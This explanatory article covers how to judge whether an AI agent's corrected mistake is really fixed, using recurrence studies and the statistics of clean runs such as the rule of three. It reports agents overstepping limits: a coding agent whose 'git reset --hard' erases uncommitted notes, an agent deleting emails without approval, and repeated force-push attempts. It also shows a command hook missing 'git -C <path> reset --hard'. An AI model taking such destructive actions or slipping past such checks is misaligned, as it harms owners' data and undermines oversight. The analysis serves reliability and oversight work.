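# How long must an AI agent go without repeating a mistake before we believe it is fixed?

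## What does it mean to say that an agent's mistake is fixed?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on its own by planning, running commands, reading the results and continuing from there. Agents now write software, handle customer requests and run data analyses, and some of their mistakes are serious enough that people want to prevent a repeat. People usually respond by changing something, such as a line in the agent's instructions, and then waiting. If the mistake doesn't recur for a while, they start to call it fixed. Statistics can help determine whether they have waited long enough, but only once they have defined "fixed".

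For example, a coding agent works every day in one folder tracked by git, the program most developers use to keep a history of their files. Git stores a snapshot, called a commit, only when someone asks for one, so anything written since the last commit exists only in the folder. When a conflict stopped a git operation halfway, the agent cleared it with `git reset --hard`, which returns files to their state at the last commit, and this erased the owner's uncommitted notes. According to *Reset Demystified*, a chapter of Git's official handbook, this is one of very few git commands that destroy data, and uncommitted work lost this way is unrecoverable. The owner added a rule to the agent's instruction file against running `git reset --hard` while there is uncommitted work. A month has passed since then, and nobody has noticed anything missing.

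The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real failure. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a ledger of 118 failures by the AI agents that edit one personal repository, including a hard reset that wiped uncommitted notes.

The month without a known repeat doesn't establish that the mistake is fixed. The owner doesn't know how often the agent faced the same situation again, and if that happened only twice, the month is weak evidence. The rule may not have been in the model's context those times. A repeat that lost only two lines could have gone unnoticed. The company that supplies the model may have replaced it in the third week. The original reset may also have been a rare mistake that would not have recurred within a month even without the rule.

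### Chances to fail, and why the same input can give different results

An *opportunity* is an occasion when the agent could make the mistake. In this case, it is each time the agent has to get out of a broken git state while there is uncommitted work in the folder. Suppose the logs contain 20 of these for the month. The *error rate* is the probability of the mistake per opportunity. A *correction* is any change meant to stop the mistake, and a *recurrence* is a failure of the same kind after the correction went in. A *clean run* is an unbroken sequence of opportunities with no observed recurrence. The owner therefore has a clean run of 20, and the 30 days matter only because they contained those 20 opportunities.

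A *confidence level* describes how reliable a method of drawing conclusions is. If a method for declaring agents safe has 95% confidence, and people use it on many agents that are still too error-prone, it will wrongly pass at most one in 20 of them. This doesn't mean that a particular agent that passes has a 95% chance of being fine.

An agent's mistake has a probability because language models, unlike most programs, generally don't give the same output every time they get the same input. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next actions: look up the order (63.7%), escalate the case (20.2%), ask a clarifying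 question (14.2%) or deny the request (1.9%). On identical input, this agent would deny the request about once in 50 tries, so 20 tries in a row without a denial would not be unusual. Halving the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, cuts the chance of a denial to 0.1%, and doubling it raises the chance to almost 8%.

Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer each time. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues set the temperature to zero and asked an open Qwen model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because a server processes requests in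 batches, and the batch size varies with other users' traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the problem as a normal part of how companies run these models. In an agent, one different token can mean a different command, which changes everything after it.

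In daily use, an agent rarely gets exactly the same input twice. Hydari and Iqbal also list changes in memory, retrieved documents, tool results and files. So even an agent that always responds the same way to the same input would have an error rate, meaning the share of situations it gets wrong.

It is hard to verify that an occasional mistake is fixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) runs each task several times and scores the agent's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an agent always makes a mistake in a given situation, repeating the situation once or twice after a correction will show whether anything has changed. The git reset was probably an occasional mistake, so one or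 two repeats would not be enough.

### Four claims that "fixed" can stand for

Someone who calls a mistake fixed could be claiming any of these:

1. The error rate is now zero.
2. The error rate is below a stated tolerance.
3. The error rate is lower than it was before the correction.
4. The mistake would stay away even if someone removed the correction.

No clean run, however long, proves that the rate is zero, since an agent that fails once in a million opportunities will almost always get through a few thousand without failing. Evidence for a zero rate has to come from how the system is built. For example, the agent may have no permission to alter the files, or a check may intercept every route to the mistake. But it is easy to miss a route when writing such a check. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the correction for the reset was a hook, a small program that inspects each command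 before it runs. The hook only matched `reset` directly after `git`, so it missed `git -C <path> reset --hard`, which is the same command with a folder named first.

A claim that an agent's error rate is tolerable needs a stated limit, such as fewer than one failure in 100 opportunities, at 95% confidence. This is usually the claim that matters when deciding whether to leave an agent unattended. The evidence for it is the number of opportunities and recurrences since the correction, and the old error rate isn't needed. How low the limit should be depends on the damage a failure does. An owner with hourly backups can tolerate a higher rate of resets than one without. Rabanser and colleagues score how often an agent breaks a constraint separately from how bad the breaches are, and they keep safety out of their overall average because an agent can behave well 99% of the time and do something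 catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

Showing that the rate of a mistake has fallen requires an earlier rate to compare it with, which is often missing because people record failures but not the occasions when all went well. Even a real fall can leave the rate too high. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had been told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user agreed. After the software condensed the long conversation into a summary, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. Restating the rule reduced that to 13 of 100, but few people would trust an agent with their inbox at that rate.

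The claim that the mistake would stay away without the correction is about the model's own behavior, so a clean run with a hook in place can't support it. The run looks the same whether the agent has stopped trying the command or tries it every week. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's session logs, the hook blocked all four attempts at a force-push, a command that can overwrite shared history. The attempts did no damage, but the agent was still making them. Testing the claim requires runs with the correction switched off, preferably in a *replay*, a reconstruction of the original situation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed the git incident on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the hook and three times without. In all six runs the model saved the uncommitted changes to a file first and never tried the reset. That is encouraging, but the hook had nothing to block, and three runs per condition can't show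 that a failure is gone. This claim matters mostly when someone wants to remove the correction.

### What counts as the same mistake

The definition of a recurrence includes the words "of the same kind", so someone has to decide which mistakes count as the same kind. The owner's rule names one command, but other git commands do the same harm. For example, `git checkout` with a file name overwrites that file in the folder without checking for unsaved changes. A user of the code editor Cursor lost uncommitted work to another such command, as described in the forum thread *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a second Cursor user described several helper agents working in one folder and overwriting each other's edits, which can happen without any git command.

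Now suppose the owner of the running example reads the month's log line by line and finds two things nobody had noticed. On day 12 the agent ran `git restore` on a file and a few unsaved lines disappeared. On day 24 one helper agent overwrote another's uncommitted edits. The same month then gives three different records:

| What counts as a recurrence | Opportunities | Recurrences | Clean run at day 30 |
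|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` with uncommitted work present | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Any git command that discards uncommitted work | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| Any loss of uncommitted work through the agent | 300 | 2 | 60 |

The last row has many more opportunities because, under the broadest definition, any edit to a folder with uncommitted work is a chance to fail. That definition gives more recurrences than the one above it but a lower error rate, since two losses in 300 opportunities is 0.7% and one in 20 is 5%. Rates based on different definitions aren't comparable.

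Researchers also differ on what counts as the same mistake. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated homes, and its error recurrence rate includes both repeats of a failed action and violations of a pattern the agent should have learned. In one scenario, after being corrected to put a knife and then a spoon in a drawer, an agent that leaves a fork on the table has failed to apply the lesson. A narrower definition can hide a recurring problem, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger shows. The repository's documentation kept going out of date, and each new automatic check targeted one form of the problem, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. Every correction would count as a success if each form were treated as a separate mistake, but none would if all out-of-date documentation were treated as the same one.

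The right definition depends on what the owner wants to know. To judge the rule, it makes sense to count only the failures it was supposed to prevent, which excludes the clash between helper agents. Every loss counts if the owner is deciding whether unsaved work is safe near this agent. In both cases the owner should write down the definition before opening the log, because afterwards it is very tempting to choose one that excludes an inconvenient event.

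### Kinds of correction, and what can undo them

Many things that people call fixes aren't corrections in the sense used here. Of the 118 failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, 57 ended with someone repairing the damaged document or record and nothing more, which left the agent exactly as it was. Another 23 led to a new or edited written rule and 38 to executable code. The main kinds of correction differ a lot in how they can stop working:

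| Correction | Model upgrade | Failed retrieval | Changed prompt or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction typed into the conversation | Can weaken it | Not relevant | Can delete it |
| Rule in an instruction file | Can weaken it | Matters if the file loads only on demand | Can delete or contradict it |
| Lesson stored in the agent's memory | Can weaken it | Disables it | Can crowd it out |
| Executable check or permission | Can expose a gap in it | No effect | No effect |
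| Retraining | Can erase it | No effect | Can weaken it |
| Safer surroundings, such as automatic commits | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Instructions typed into a conversation are the most easily lost. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may leave the instruction out. The summarizers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of such constraints on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that on one set of programming tasks the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating. In real coding sessions, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, such as "Never run this command", disappeared around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

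A rule in a file lasts longer. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the project's main instruction file reloads from disk after compaction, while rules in subfolders return only when the agent next opens a matching file. The documentation describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model may read a rule and still break it. An agent in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) tried the same failed training setup at least six times despite an instruction not to test it again. A new rule can also disable an old one if they conflict, since Claude may pick arbitrarily between them.

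An agent must also retrieve a stored lesson at the right moment. *MemFail* (2026) describes a memory system that had stored the fact that a woman writes postcards only from her hometown, but returned a vaguer note about "certain visits", so the model answered wrongly. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), failures to retrieve the needed note were the largest class of error even for strong memory systems. As the systems improved, a growing share of the errors came from the model not using notes it had received.

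The great advantage of executable checks is that they don't depend on the model following instructions. But a new model could word its commands in a way that the old model never used and the checks don't catch. Automatic commits remove most of the opportunities for the mistake without changing the agent's habits.

A model upgrade can undo any fix that relies on the model following written instructions. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that a new model may interpret the same prompt differently, and that providers sometimes update hosted models without publishing what changed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models and found that even upgrades that raised the total score made performance reliably worse on up to 8.3% of individual test items. An upgrade can also undo a fix made by retraining, because the next version may come from a different round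 of training.

None of these losses triggers a warning. If the git rule drops out of the agent's context in the second week, the agent keeps working and the clean run keeps growing, even though the rule played no part in the later opportunities. The month counts as evidence about the rule only if the owner knows whether the rule was loaded at each of the 20 opportunities. Claude Code can log which instruction files it loads and when, but the owner has to set up this logging before the month begins.

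## How often do corrected mistakes come back in AI agents?

Corrected mistakes often come back, but it is hard to say how often. Rates measured in 2026 range from 3% to 81%, and the studies counted different things as a return. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger of 118 failures, which records whether each one recurred, is the closest evidence to what an owner would see watching one agent from day to day.

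### Six weeks of failures in one repository

For each failure, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi searched the commit history, change logs, two audit reports and a diary for another failure of the same kind after the fix, up to 15 October 2026. The ledger lists 39 failures as recurred, 8 as not recurred and 71 as unknown. A failure could count as "did not recur" only if at least seven days had passed since its fix. Of the 71 unknowns, 53 had been fixed for less than seven days, and for the other 18 the records contained no evidence either way.

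| Category | Failures | Recurred | Did not recur | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Runtime or provider failure | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Sync and concurrency | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rule violation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or privacy risk | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
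| Malformed output or crash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

The seven-day rule prevents a mistake fixed on the last evening of the study from counting as cured. But the rule applies only to successes. A mistake that returns after two days counts as a recurrence immediately, while one that hasn't returned after two days counts as unknown. Recurrences are therefore overrepresented among the 47 known outcomes, and the resulting rate of 83% (39 of 47) is too high. The true share of mistakes that had returned by 15 October is between 33%, if none of those with unknown outcomes had returned, and 93%, if all of them had.

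Seven days can also be too short. A guard program in the repository blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm happened again weeks later. The rule also counts days instead of chances to repeat the mistake, so a mistake in a monthly job could count as fixed before the job runs again.

Two audits of the whole repository distort the figures for the largest category, out-of-date documentation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran them on 14 October, one day before the cutoff, and recorded 35 new cases. These had only a day to recur, so they are almost certainly the 35 unknowns in the first row. The 13 earlier cases all recurred, partly because the category is so broad that any newly outdated page counts as a repeat. Excluding documentation, 26 of 70 failures recurred, 8 did not and 36 are unknown. In the category that includes the git reset, one failure recurred,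 one did not and four are unknown, which is far too few to draw conclusions about destructive commands.

The recurrence labels are somewhat uncertain. A second AI model relabeled 30 randomly chosen failures without seeing the first set of labels, and it agreed with the first on 22. Cohen's kappa was 0.56, usually considered moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In all eight disagreements, one model cited concrete evidence and the other answered "unknown". The models agreed on all 11 failures for which both gave a definite answer. The recorded recurrences are therefore probably real, but some of the unknowns may be recurrences that one model missed.

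Other features of the ledger make its results hard to apply elsewhere. One person designed the repository, wrote most of the fixes and settled the coding disagreements. The logging policy was to record every *repeatable* failure, which tends to leave out one-off mistakes and so raises the share that recur. The ledger also omits small errors corrected in conversation. Nearly half the fixes only repaired a damaged document, so some of the 39 recurrences followed a repair that did not change the agent.

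### Giving an agent the same task again

An experiment can avoid the problem of unknown outcomes by giving the agent the same task several times. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* with 185 tasks that an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B had failed. The tasks came from three benchmarks: 101 from GAIA (research questions), 44 from Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and 40 from Claw-Eval (office tools such as email and calendars).

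The Self-Direction system stores each lesson as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that it can load or remove without changing the original model. After a failure, the agent reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of better behavior, and the system trains an adapter on them. Each adapter has about 0.02% as many parameters as the model, takes up about 85 MB, and trains in around eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The system files the adapter with a description of the task. When the agent later fails at a task with a similar description, the system loads the adapter for another try.

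An "encounter" in this experiment is one more meeting with the same task, with up to two full attempts allowed. The comparison agent also got two attempts per encounter but stored no lesson. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| | Stored adapters | Plain retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first encounter | 52 of 185 | 42 of 185 |
| Also solved at the second | 40 | 22 |
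| Also solved at the third | 35 | 18 |
| Share of first successes still holding at the third | 67.3% | 42.9% |

The plain-retry column shows that one success is weak evidence of a fix. The agent learned nothing between encounters, yet it solved 42 tasks it had previously failed, and more than half of those successes did not last. With adapters, a third of the repairs still failed by the third encounter.

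The failure rate also fell as the run of successes grew. With adapters, 12 of 52 repaired tasks (23%) failed at the second encounter, and 5 of the remaining 40 (13%) failed at the third. With plain retrying, the rate fell from 48% to 18%, even though that agent was not learning. This is probably because the least reliable successes dropped out first.

Adapters helped much more on GAIA than on Terminal-Bench. On GAIA, 20 of 28 repairs held with adapters, compared with 7 of 22 with plain retrying. On Terminal-Bench, the results were nearly the same, at 7 of 13 with adapters and 6 of 12 with retrying. Most of the 185 mistakes were never reliably repaired. The agent solved only 18.9% of them at all three encounters with adapters, and 9.7% without.

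In normal operation, Self-Direction gives every task to the unchanged model first and loads an adapter only after a failure. That works for a research question, but it would be too late if the first attempt ran `git reset --hard` and erased the notes. The results also can't show how often mistakes return after ordinary retraining, because Self-Direction keeps the original weights frozen. Retraining changes weights that many skills share, so a later round can disturb an earlier fix.

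### Similar mistakes on new tasks

In daily use the exact task rarely comes back, so it matters more whether an agent makes the same kind of mistake on a different task. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a run of 500 financial questions from a benchmark called Formula. The agent kept a "playbook", a growing list of written lessons from earlier questions. It still failed 142 questions, and 115 of those failures (81%) were followed by at least one related failure. Of these, 73 were followed by at least five, and 17 by at least twenty.

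Software converted the description and diagnosis of each error into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It counted two failures as related if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction, was above 0.8. Different errors on financial questions can produce similar diagnoses, so the 81% may include pairs that a person would call separate mistakes. Failures near the end of the run had few later questions in which to recur, which lowers the figure. The ledger had the same problem with mistakes fixed in its last week.

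How often mistakes come back depends on what counts as a repeat, as simulated household tasks from Liang and colleagues show. In one set of tasks, the agent's history shows that an action fails, for example because a drawer is locked, and a later task gives the agent a chance to try it again. Four commercial models repeated known failures in an average of 14.1% to 20.2% of the decisions that depended on memory. In another set, which includes the fork example, the same models erred in 15.3% to 41.9% of such decisions. GPT-5.4-mini's error rate was 17.5% on the first set and 41.9% on the second, so it was much better at avoiding an action it had seen fail than at extending a correction to a new object.

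The memory system can matter as much as the model. With the history supplied as text, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B repeated known failures at a rate of 24.7%. With a memory system that Liang and colleagues built for such tasks, the rate fell to 3.0%, while GPT-5.4-mini's rate barely changed, from 17.5% to 17.1%. Qwen's success rate on those tasks rose only from 45.3% to 47.9%, because it often avoided the known failure but still didn't take the right action.

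Whether a repeat counts may depend on whether the agent recovers from it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied 613 pairs of earlier and later errors within the same task. When the later error was of the same type as the earlier one, the agent recovered from it without help 76.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% across all pairs. A log that records only whether the task succeeded would miss many of these repeats, which may be acceptable when the error is a mistyped search but not when it is a deletion.

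### Taking back something the agent has saved

Some mistakes come from a false or unsuitable statement in the agent's memory. The obvious correction is to tell the agent that the statement is wrong. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works in cases of sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whatever a user claims. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and that every item should be cataloged and kept. In a fresh chat, someone asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalog everything.

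In the second chat, the agent's only access to the first was through notes it had chosen to save. A judge model scored whether the later answers sided with the claim, reasoned from it, treated it as fact or stretched it further. The failure rate is the average of these four measures. Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, it was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not.

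Mao and colleagues then tried corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3, with two turns of conversation between the chats:

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Agent told to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking the agent to change the note reduced failures about twice as much as a spoken retraction did. But these percentages aren't recurrence rates. Without any correction, MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, and when it saved nothing it still failed about 30% of the time, because the follow-up questions prompted the error. Editing the note lowered the failure rate to roughly that level.

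About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after the user had asked twice for a correction or deletion. The later answers improved anyway, but another chat could still pick up the old claims. After asking an agent to forget something, it is worth checking the notes file.

### How a corrected error returns

An agent may have the right lesson stored but retrieve the wrong one. Kansal and colleagues tested the effect of this on GAIA by loading the least relevant adapter after a failure. The agent then recovered from 9.6% of its failures, compared with 27.7% for the full system, and did worse than an agent that simply tried again.

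Too many lessons can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues tracked an agent on a financial data labeling benchmark as it added lessons to a playbook that it could not revise or delete from. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked at 57% after 150 training steps. By step 1,000, the playbook's 919 entries had buried the task instructions and accuracy had fallen to 7%, mostly because the agent no longer gave answers in the required form.

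An agent can also overwrite a correct entry in its memory. Some agents keep a single running summary and rewrite it after every step, working from the previous version. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, traced two false statements through such a summary. The agent was in a kitchen with an empty pot, but according to its summary, it was in the bathroom and the pot contained an unknown substance. The next rewrite corrected the location, and a later one got it wrong again. The claim about the pot survived repeated observations that the pot was empty, then became vague and disappeared without ever being corrected. Choi and colleagues picked this one episode after the fact, so it shows that a corrected error can return, but not how often this happens.

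Corrected mistakes are hardest to notice when they return through old records. Many agents keep logs of past work and derive rules from them. Suppose the agent in the git example once noted that `git reset --hard` clears a stuck operation, and then used the command successfully several times when there was nothing to lose. If the owner deletes the note but the logs of those successes remain, the agent may write the same note again the next time it searches them for useful methods. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

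Their evidence for it is suggestive. They flagged a stored rule as suspect when tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from logs of tasks that used a flagged rule, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since they lower the success rate of any rule used on them.

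In a separate test, agents that discarded each derived rule after a single use did better than agents that stored it, in all four settings tried. With the Llama-4-Scout model on simulated household tasks, the success rate was 54.7% without stored rules and 26.7% with them. This supports being careful about what an agent stores, but it doesn't necessarily show that mistakes came back, because a stored rule can also do harm when it is retrieved in the wrong situation. Discarding rules also leaves the old logs in place, and a mistake can return through those. To prevent that, the agent's owner has to remove or annotate the records in which the mistake looked like a success.

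### What these figures can supply as a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a group of similar cases, which people use as a starting estimate for a new one. An owner who has just added a rule would like to know how often such rules fail. The studies answer several different questions:

| Study | What counts as a return | Share that returned |
|---|---|---|
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | Another failure of the same kind in the records | 33% to 93%, depending on the unknowns |
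| Kansal and colleagues | Failing a once-repaired task at either of the next two encounters | 33% with adapters, 57% with plain retrying |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A later failure with a similar diagnosis | 81% |
| Liang and colleagues | Repeating an action already shown to fail | 14% to 20% of decisions for four commercial models |

These numbers can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The first and third rows are shares of past failures, which grow as a longer record gives each mistake more chances to return. The fourth row is close to an error rate per opportunity, but for simulated household tasks. The second row also comes from counted opportunities, but each allowed two attempts and involved a task the model had already failed.

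In the ledger, at least a third of failures came back within weeks, and in the repeated-task experiment, a third of the repairs failed within two further encounters. These figures justify some initial doubt about a new correction, such as the rule in the git example. But neither study gives the probability that the agent in that example, with the rule in its instructions, will run the command the next time it faces a broken git state.

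Such rates also go out of date quickly. In Mao and colleagues' tests under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for its successor, GPT-6-Sol. A base rate measured on one generation of models could be several times too high for the next, or too low if an upgrade breaks a fix.

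## What does a clean run show about the error rate?

A clean run can rule out high error rates but not low ones. The owner in the git example has a clean run of 20 opportunities. If the agent still ran the destructive reset at 20% of opportunities, it would avoid the mistake 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time. At an error rate of 5% it would do so 36% of the time, and at 1%, 82% of the time. This run is good evidence against a rate of 20% and almost no evidence against a rate of 1%.

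### The exact bound and the rule of three

These percentages come from repeated multiplication. An agent with error rate *p* gets through one opportunity without the mistake with probability 1 − *p*, through two with probability (1 − *p*)², and through *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of a short equation:

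(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% *upper confidence bound*, the highest error rate the data don't rule out at that confidence level. For a clean run of 20, it is 13.9%, so the owner can be 95% confident only that the agent fails on fewer than about one in seven opportunities.

There is a shortcut for longer runs. Taking logarithms turns the first line into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same equation also gives the clean run needed to rule out a given rate:

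| Error rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | Rule of three (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 30 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 60 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |

Lowering the limit on the error rate tenfold takes about ten times as many opportunities without a mistake, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. Engineers use the same numbers to test hardware. *Sample size required for no failures*, from the documentation of the Python package reliability, gives an example in which 2,995 LEDs must be tested without a failure to show 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence. If one LED fails, the test no longer shows 99.9% reliability at that confidence level, although the batch may still be that reliable.

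The rule became well known through medicine. Louis gave it in a statistics journal in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors two years later in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) includes an example from the 1983 paper. An established contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one.

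Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. A bound of 12% implies a series of only about 25 patients.

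Later refinements to the rule of three matter mainly for short runs. *A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) examined how well the rule works in small samples and proposed alternatives, including 3/(*n* + 1), which comes from assuming beforehand that all error rates are equally likely. In a letter published in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne calculated that 3/*n* is at least 20% too high for runs shorter than 9 and 7.8% too high for a run of 20, and proposed 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound for runs of 3 or more. A spreadsheet can calculate the exact bound, so the approximations are unnecessary.

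### When only the time is known

Sometimes an owner knows how long an agent has been working but not how many chances it had to repeat the mistake. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/*T* failures per hour. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, gives the equivalent lower bound on the average time between failures, *T*/2.996. For a system that ran for 800 hours without failing, that lower bound is 267 hours.

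For the git owner's 30 days without a reset, the bound is 0.1 failures per day, so the mistake could still happen once every ten days on average.

### Why some sources give 3.7/*n*

Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the lower end is zero and can't be wrong, so the upper end is a 97.5% bound. Since ln(0.025) is −3.69, this bound is about 3.7/*n*.

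The table in Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses this two-sided version, so it gives 0.37% for 1,000 clean cases where the rule of three gives 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 368 opportunities this way instead of 299. Scholz (2007) puts the increase in trials at 23% in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, and recommends the one-sided bound when the worry is that a risk might be too high, as it is for the owner. Both versions are valid, but they give limits of 14% and 17% for the same clean run of 20, so it helps to state which one was used.

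### What "95% confident" means here

"95% confident that the error rate is below 5%" contains two probabilities. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the same family of bounds to test agents trained by reinforcement learning, distinguishes the 5%, which is the failure rate someone is willing to tolerate, from the 95%, which describes uncertainty due to limited data. Extending a clean run from 59 opportunities to 90 raises the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same 5% limit, but it doesn't make the agent more reliable.

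The 95% describes the method, not any one result. Scholz simulated 1,000 samples of 100 trials at each of several known failure rates and calculated a bound from each sample. The lowest possible bound, from a sample with no failures, is 2.95%. When the true rate was 2.9%, none of the 1,000 bounds was too low. When it was 3.0%, 3.8% of the bounds were too low, and when it was 4.0%, only 1.7% were, because fewer samples had no failures. How often a *passing* agent is bad also depends on how many agents were bad to begin with, and therefore on prior beliefs.

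A best guess at the error rate should be lower than the bound. For the clean run of 20, the bound is 13.9%, but *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) suggests 1/(2.5*n) as an estimate, which gives 2%. Another common choice is to count the next opportunity as a failure, which gives 1/21, or 4.8%. According to Scholz, this estimate is an upper bound with only about 63% confidence.

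Using the bound as an estimate can even give false reassurance. Winkler and colleagues describe one coauthor's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate were zero, she would certainly have had the disorder. The chance that she had it was 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with their own best estimate. The supposedly cautious bound therefore put her risk at about a third of what their best estimate gave.

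Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, explain that the rule puts an upper limit of three on the *average* number of failures in the next *n* opportunities, and the actual number can be higher by chance. People sometimes read the rule as a forecast that the actual number will be at most three. That forecast has a confidence of only 87.5% to 93.75%, so they suggest a "rule of four" for forecasting.

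### Why zero failures doesn't mean a zero rate

The exact bound on the error rate gets smaller as the clean run gets longer, but it never reaches zero. Some people still conclude that the rate is zero. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) begins with a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because there had never been an incident at the site.

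A margin-of-error formula taught in many introductory courses can make a clean run look like proof that the error rate is zero. The margin depends on the square root of *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*, where *f* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of opportunities to fail. With no failures, *f* is zero, so the margin is also zero, and the formula gives an error rate of 0% ± 0% after 20 opportunities or after two. The formula relies on an approximation that breaks down near zero, so the exact bound is the better figure to report.

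### Starting again after each failure

Suppose the owner trusts the agent after a clean run of 299, and resets the counter to zero whenever the agent fails. Even an agent that nobody has fixed will eventually pass this test.

The average wait is easy to derive. Let *E*(*n*) be the average number of opportunities until an agent with error rate *p* first completes a clean run of *n*. It first has to complete a run of *n* − 1, which takes *E*(*n* − 1) on average, and then it faces one more opportunity. With probability *p* it fails there and has to start over, which costs another *E*(*n*):

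*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + *p* × *E*(*n*)

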